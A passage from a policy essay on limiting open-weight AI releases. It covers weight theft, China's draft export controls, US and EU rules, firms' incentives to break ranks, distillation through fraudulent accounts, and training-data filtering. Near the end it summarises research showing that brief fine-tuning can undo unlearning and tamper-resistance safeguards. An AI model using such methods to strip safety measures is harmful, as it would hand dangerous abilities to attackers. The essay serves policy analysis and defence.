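Leaks and thefts are the most serious problem for a strategy of withholding models. Zhang summarises five levels of attacker that RAND uses to assess the security of model weights. The first covers amateurs, and the second a skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000. The third includes criminal syndicates and insiders, and the top two cover operations by leading cyber powers. Most grassroots groups probably fall into the first two levels, so they would struggle to break into a well-defended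 company. They would have a better chance with help from an employee or customer who already had access.

In a similar case in January 2024, a compressed copy of an unreleased Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face. The company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify its source. Punishment should work better against such insiders than against anonymous copiers, because only a limited number of people have authorised access and their names are on record, though a committed insider might still accept the punishment.

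Specialised fine-tuning already causes harm through models that companies did not directly supply. Wang and colleagues found 16 models aimed at named online creators, and the models' makers said they had used the creators' social media content. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The base models are already public, so it is too late to withhold them.

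But many people who make such models sell their work. One group of 668 related models advertised custom work and displayed 914 completed commissions. Wang and colleagues found that 43 per cent of the outside links in model descriptions, excluding links to other copies, led to sites where users pay for access. Payment companies can therefore pressure these sellers, as they did Civitai.

For language models, specialised training seems to contribute less so far. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the GitHub projects as explicitly malicious, but the hacking and malware tools it examined ran on ordinary redistributed models. The tools' makers added the harmful purpose through instructions and surrounding software, so the upstream model supplied most of the ability. Specialised training would contribute more if companies learned to leave dangerous knowledge out of their models and volunteers found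 ways to put it back.

Finally, some models need so little compute that a group could train one without any upstream release. AlphaFold, the protein model, took nearly 5,000 times less compute than Covenant-72B. Renting enough chips for a single AlphaFold-sized run would probably cost a few hundred dollars. Limits on large companies would not stop such a project. The group would still need scientific skill, suitable data and many attempts before one succeeded. AlphaFold's training data came from a public collection of protein structures, so it may be impossible to withhold the data for some biological models.

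## Can limits on releases by large firms hold?

Limits on large firms would do more against redistributors than any other form of denial. They can probably hold for a few narrow abilities, at least for a while. Several firms held back weights or dangerous skills in 2026. But at the start of December 2026, firms in China, the United States and the European Union could still publish most of their powerful models, so restraint depended largely on each firm's choice, and a single firm that chooses to publish can supply everybody.

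### Punishing firms to deny everyone else

A firm that can train a leading model has offices, bank accounts, business licences and executives who want to avoid court. In the decision rule, its q is close to one because it publishes under its own name, and a government can make S very large. A threat that would not deter an anonymous copier can therefore stop the firm's release. The copier then has nothing new to spread, so their p falls even though nobody has identified or frightened them.

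Suppose a firm with $10 billion in annual sales expects to gain $200 million from publishing a model, through new cloud customers and a better reputation among engineers. If a law banned the release and set the fine at 3 per cent of sales, and the firm had an 80 per cent chance of paying it, the expected fine would be $240 million, so the firm would do better not to publish.

Governments can also change B for a firm, which they can rarely do for someone who publishes on principle. A company that gives weights away to win customers may keep them private if a government contract is worth more.

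The threat of punishment is much weaker against a firm that has no staff, assets or sales within a government's reach, and a government may not want to punish its own national champion. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is the firm's decision to publish.

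### China's draft export controls

China's rules matter most. Chinese laboratories provide practically all the up-to-date open language models, as Graham Webster of Stanford University wrote in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (Transpacifica, mid-2026). He was discussing a Reuters report that China's Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to talk about limiting foreign access to their best models.

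On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The table lists the entries most relevant to open weights, based on the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Export prohibited |
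| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | Licence required |
| Weights, source code and architecture of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, with at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the global top ten for certain capabilities | Licence required |
| Access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No control |

A model needs a licence if it meets the compute, size or ranking test. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the size test. That test is crude, since a firm could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters and probably lose little performance.

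The ranking test would keep pace with the frontier, unlike a fixed amount of compute. But a dangerous model that met only this test would no longer be controlled once ten others overtook it. The Ministry of Commerce also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to its answers to journalists, reproduced by the Chinese technology site ITHome in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). This makes sense as a way to protect a national lead, but it does less to keep an ability from terrorists, who may not need the latest model. But in the same answers, the ministry justified controls on malicious code partly by the danger that "non-state actors" might obtain it.

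Most open releases would remain easy under China's proposed AI export controls. Technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source publication, would be exempt. A firm publishing restricted technology could use "automatic authorization", which the ministry describes as clearance on filing. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville, a specialist on Chinese AI, who thought it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Akin lists automatic authorization only for restricted technologies, so the ban on malicious-code systems could be the strictest part of the draft for open models.

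The exemption for public files would also presumably let other people go on sharing a restricted model that a firm had published without permission, even though the government could punish the firm.

Under a part of the scheme that took effect immediately, firms must register with the ministry before exporting any listed technology. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the requirement covers licensing model weights for use abroad, even if the Chinese firm keeps the intellectual property. Registration lets officials monitor exports, but it is not a licence.

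DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations by 23 October, a week after the announcement. MiniMax said its registration covered some recent models and some it was about to release, according to *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The News International's *China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment* (2026) called the registrations an approval, which is probably an overstatement.

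Public consultation closed on 15 November. Global Times' state-media commentary *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* then repeated the promise of "immediate approval upon filing" for open-source releases. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal. For now, the system falls far short of a ban, but it gives Chinese officials advance notice of a release and a chance to object.

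### Firms that held back

Some Chinese firms became more cautious before the rules were final. In November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 only after security reviews and after warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems, which gave some defenders a short head start.

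Ding and Anderson link the reduced cyber abilities to the government's proposed export ban. If they are right, the proposal deterred firms before anyone could enforce it. Large firms respond to such signals because, unlike pseudonymous uploaders, they expect to deal with the same officials for years.

Firms may keep models closed for reasons other than safety and regulation. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, and Webster argued in Transpacifica that this looked like a business decision, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing theirs. In the United States, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive security work, while Meta, once a vocal advocate of open models, had stepped back from them, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

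A firm that withholds a model for commercial reasons denies others its capabilities just as well as one that withholds it for safety, but it will do so only while it is profitable. A firm that has fallen behind often has the most to gain from publishing its model, because a free model can win users who would not pay for a second-best product.

These measures also came after many capable models had become public. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The hackers could keep using that model even if firms withheld later ones.

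### American and European rules

American policy in 2026 was stricter towards closed models than towards open ones. In June the government ordered Anthropic to stop non-Americans from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. As Dawn reported, the company found screening its users too complicated and took both models offline. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6.

In August the White House showed companies its plan for testing advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan was voluntary and left out open models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities would be tested at first, though open models might be included later if they made a breakthrough.

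The opposite would follow from the case for denial, since a test before release is the last chance to stop an open model.

American officials have made several threats against Chinese open models but imposed few limits on them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* summarised a July New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese firms could face sanctions if they had stolen American technology through distillation. By November the administration was considering the milder step of requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters, in a report carried by Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, added that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing the Chinese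 companies.

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives wanted to go further. Their November report recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such bans could protect the government's networks, but they would not prevent a hobbyist from downloading the models, and they would influence a Chinese firm's decision to publish only if American customers were a large part of its B.

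The EU's AI Act places duties on developers without forbidding publication. Developers of general-purpose models must normally document how the model works, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts free and open-source models from most of the documentation, but not from the rules on copyright and training data. Models that pose "systemic risk" don't get this exemption, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk.

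The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but this cannot retrieve copies people have downloaded.

A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the code concentrates on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model, because open models are hard to monitor after release. A developer that takes these duties seriously might decide not to publish. But the Act mainly makes firms examine a release and leaves them considerable room to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

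### If one firm breaks ranks

*Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Suppose that n firms can each train a model with the dangerous ability, and that each independently abstains from publishing it with probability a. The chance that all of them abstain is

a^n

which falls quickly as the number of firms grows.

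| Chance that each firm abstains | 5 firms | 10 firms | 20 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If ten firms are each 95 per cent likely to hold back, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one publishes. To bring that down to 5 per cent, each firm would have to be about 99.5 per cent likely to hold back. If the 95 per cent figure covers only one year, the chance that all ten hold back for three years is 21 per cent. New firms would also gain the ability during those years as training costs fell, which would lower the chance further.

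Assuming that firms decide independently is too pessimistic if they follow common rules. If the ten firms are based in two countries, five in each, and each government has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all its firms from publishing, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. The result depends on the number of independent decisions, and a law can turn five decisions into one. If one government changes its mind, five firms may publish at once, but for deterrence by denial that is hardly worse than a single release.

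Firms also watch one another. Suppose a firm gains G from publishing and puts a cost of H on being the one that lets a dangerous ability out. That cost, which might include lawsuits and a bad conscience, matters only if none of the others has already done so. The firm therefore abstains if

a^(n − 1) × H > G

where a is now its estimate of how likely each of the others is to abstain. Take ten firms, with H at 10 and G at 3. A firm that thinks its rivals are 95 per cent reliable has an expected cost of 6.3 and holds back. If it thinks they are 80 per cent reliable, the expected cost is 1.3 and it publishes. Its tipping point is at about 87 per cent.

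A rumour that one firm will publish can lead others to do the same, because a firm that expects someone else to publish has little reason to forgo the gain. A modest penalty makes this less likely. An expected fine of 2 would cut the net gain from 3 to 1, and the firm would hold back as long as it thought its rivals were at least 77 per cent reliable. The fine also deters rivals, so each firm has more reason to trust the others. The fine need not be large enough to deter a firm that cares only about money, provided most firms also care about the harm or the lawsuits.

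Common rules still require agreement on what to withhold. When *Beyond the Binary* appeared in July 2025, there was no widely adopted standard for deciding when a firm could safely publish an advanced model. The declaration from that year's international AI summit in Paris endorsed open-source AI but did not address the special risks of advanced models, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

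The two governments that matter most share some interests. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either. China's proposed ban on malicious-code systems supports his view. A shared limit on attack tools or biological weapons seems possible because neither government gains from arming criminals who might attack its own hospitals. Agreeing on a limit for powerful models in general would be much harder, since China benefits when the rest of the world builds on its models.

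Each government would also have to verify that the other was keeping its side of a bargain. A release that broke the agreement would be obvious within hours, but by then the file could not be recalled. The agreement would therefore need checks before release, such as tests that both sides trust, though firms may be reluctant to show their best models to a foreign government.

### Stolen weights

A firm that decides not to publish its model's weights can still have them stolen, and the chance of at least one theft grows with the number of firms. If each of ten firms had a 2 per cent chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one within three years would be 45 per cent.

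That figure overstates the danger from grassroots groups, because most thieves would have reasons not to publish what they stole. An intelligence agency that steals a model gains an advantage over countries without it, and publishing the model would end that advantage and alert the victim. A criminal group might prefer to sell access. If only one theft in ten led to publication, the three-year chance of a public leak would be about 6 per cent.

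A thief or insider who acts on principle, by contrast, wants to publish the weights. They need access that few outsiders can get, so the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, such as vetting staff and limiting who can reach the weights, should work better against them than against spies. But these measures keep an ability out of circulation only if every firm that has it adopts them.

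### Copied abilities

Distillation is harder to prevent because it uses the service that a firm sells. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. The House report described in Yeni Şafak, citing federal investigations, also alleges that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

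If the allegation is correct, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the total would be 16 billion tokens. The hypothetical chip from the earlier examples could train a 10-billion-parameter model on that much text in about 11 days, so limits on large clusters would not prevent it, and the provider would have to detect the accounts. If better checks caught each account after a tenth as many exchanges, the same campaign would need about 240,000 accounts. That would raise k but would not make the attempt impossible.

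Distillation weakens limits on release because a firm that publishes its weights can use it to copy abilities from the model of a firm that doesn't. General skill at reasoning or programming would transfer this way, but a model that refuses to discuss dangerous biology gives a distiller few examples of it to copy. Closed models' refusals, which frustrated Hugging Face's investigators, therefore help limit the spread of dangerous abilities even when the distiller doesn't intend any misuse.

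The threat of punishment could deter the companies that distil closed models, since they are large and well known. But their main assets are in China, and the American government had not carried out its threat of sanctions by November. Volunteers could also distil a closed model, on a smaller scale and with less to lose.

### Publishing a model without its dangerous knowledge

Firms could also practice partial denial by publishing a model trained without the dangerous material. Everyone would get a useful model, but anyone who wanted its help with a weapon would have to supply the missing knowledge.

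The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and others, including researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing texts related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on such texts. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Their resistance was more than ten times that of models treated with earlier methods, which try to remove knowledge after a model is trained. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

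Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A firm could easily afford the compute. The lost documents might matter more to a biologist, whose questions are closer to the filtered subject than those in a general test.

*Deep Ignorance* also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. This is a serious weakness. A filtered model might be of little use to a novice relying on the model's own knowledge, but more useful to someone who already has the right documents.

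Resistance to 300 million tokens of training is not a large compute barrier either. Training a model of that size on that much text takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or three and a half hours on the imaginary chip. A model with 100 billion parameters would take about two days. The tests stopped at 300 million tokens, so fully restoring the knowledge might take much more training. Even so, the main obstacles are finding the right material and knowing what to do with it. Once one modifier had restored the knowledge, redistributors could copy the model as easily as any other file.

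Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has not produced lasting safeguards against simple tendencies, such as writing abusive text, or in some narrower scientific topics. They cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as one case where filtering was ineffective, and they warn that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them.

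Hacking is a particularly difficult case because attack and defence depend on much of the same knowledge. A model that can't recognise a flaw in a program can't help the program's owner repair it. Tencent's and Moonshot's reductions will therefore be a useful test if outside researchers can measure what remains. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

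A related approach, tamper-resistant training, leaves the training data alone and is meant to make a finished model's safeguards hard to remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and others reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and others retested their method and a similar one, and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat both. In 2025 Zora Che and others needed no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning to undo leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

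The contrast with the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* is large, although steps in different experiments are not equivalent. Keeping knowledge out of a model is apparently much easier than suppressing it afterwards. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes expensive.

Limits on releases by large firms may be worth having as a form of denial against people with little skill or money, who also have the fewest substitutes. But tests of those limits need to assume that someone skilled will modify the model and share the modified version.

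Filtering also eases the weakest-link problem slightly. A firm that can publish a filtered model keeps most of the commercial gain, so it has less reason to publish the full one. In the example with ten firms, if a filtered release brought in 2 of the 3 units of gain, the full release would add only 1, which has the same effect as the expected fine. Filtering costs the government almost nothing and gives the firm an incentive to comply even where no court could reach it.

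### Costs to users and countries

Many businesses now rely on the models that these limits would affect. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to different models. In August, 60 per cent of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These data are weak evidence about companies that run models on their own machines or buy directly from a developer, so the share of all AI use could be quite different.

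Price is a large part of why companies use open models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Open weights also let a company adapt a model to its own data. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If firms stopped publishing weights, companies like Anysphere would pay more or build on a weaker base, and the few firms selling closed models would face less competition. Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which were undercutting their prices, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder.

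Uren finds the House report vague about the security risks of Chinese models and agrees most with its call for better American open models. Such models would reduce dependence on China, but they would also increase the number of developers whose releases have to be limited. A government that subsidised several new developers would have to make sure that they all observed the same limits.

Limits on releases would also restrict independent safety research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed such research on a model close to the frontier. Firms could give approved researchers access to the weights of withheld models, but the firms would then choose who could look for faults.

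Countries without a leading laboratory have the most reason to object to limits on releases. In June, an American order cut foreign users off from two closed models almost overnight, whereas nobody can withdraw an open model that a country has already downloaded. Shivam expects China's controls to create similar uncertainty for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen. China's ministry has promised extra help with technology exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which could turn access to models into a diplomatic favour.

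These losses depend heavily on how much the limits cover. A company that uses Qwen to answer customers loses little if the next version cannot attack a power station, but far more if Alibaba never publishes it. A narrow limit is also easier for many firms and governments to accept, which raises *a* for each of them. But general ability at programming and science is useful for attacks too, so a firm can remove specific knowledge and still publish a model that helps a skilled attacker.
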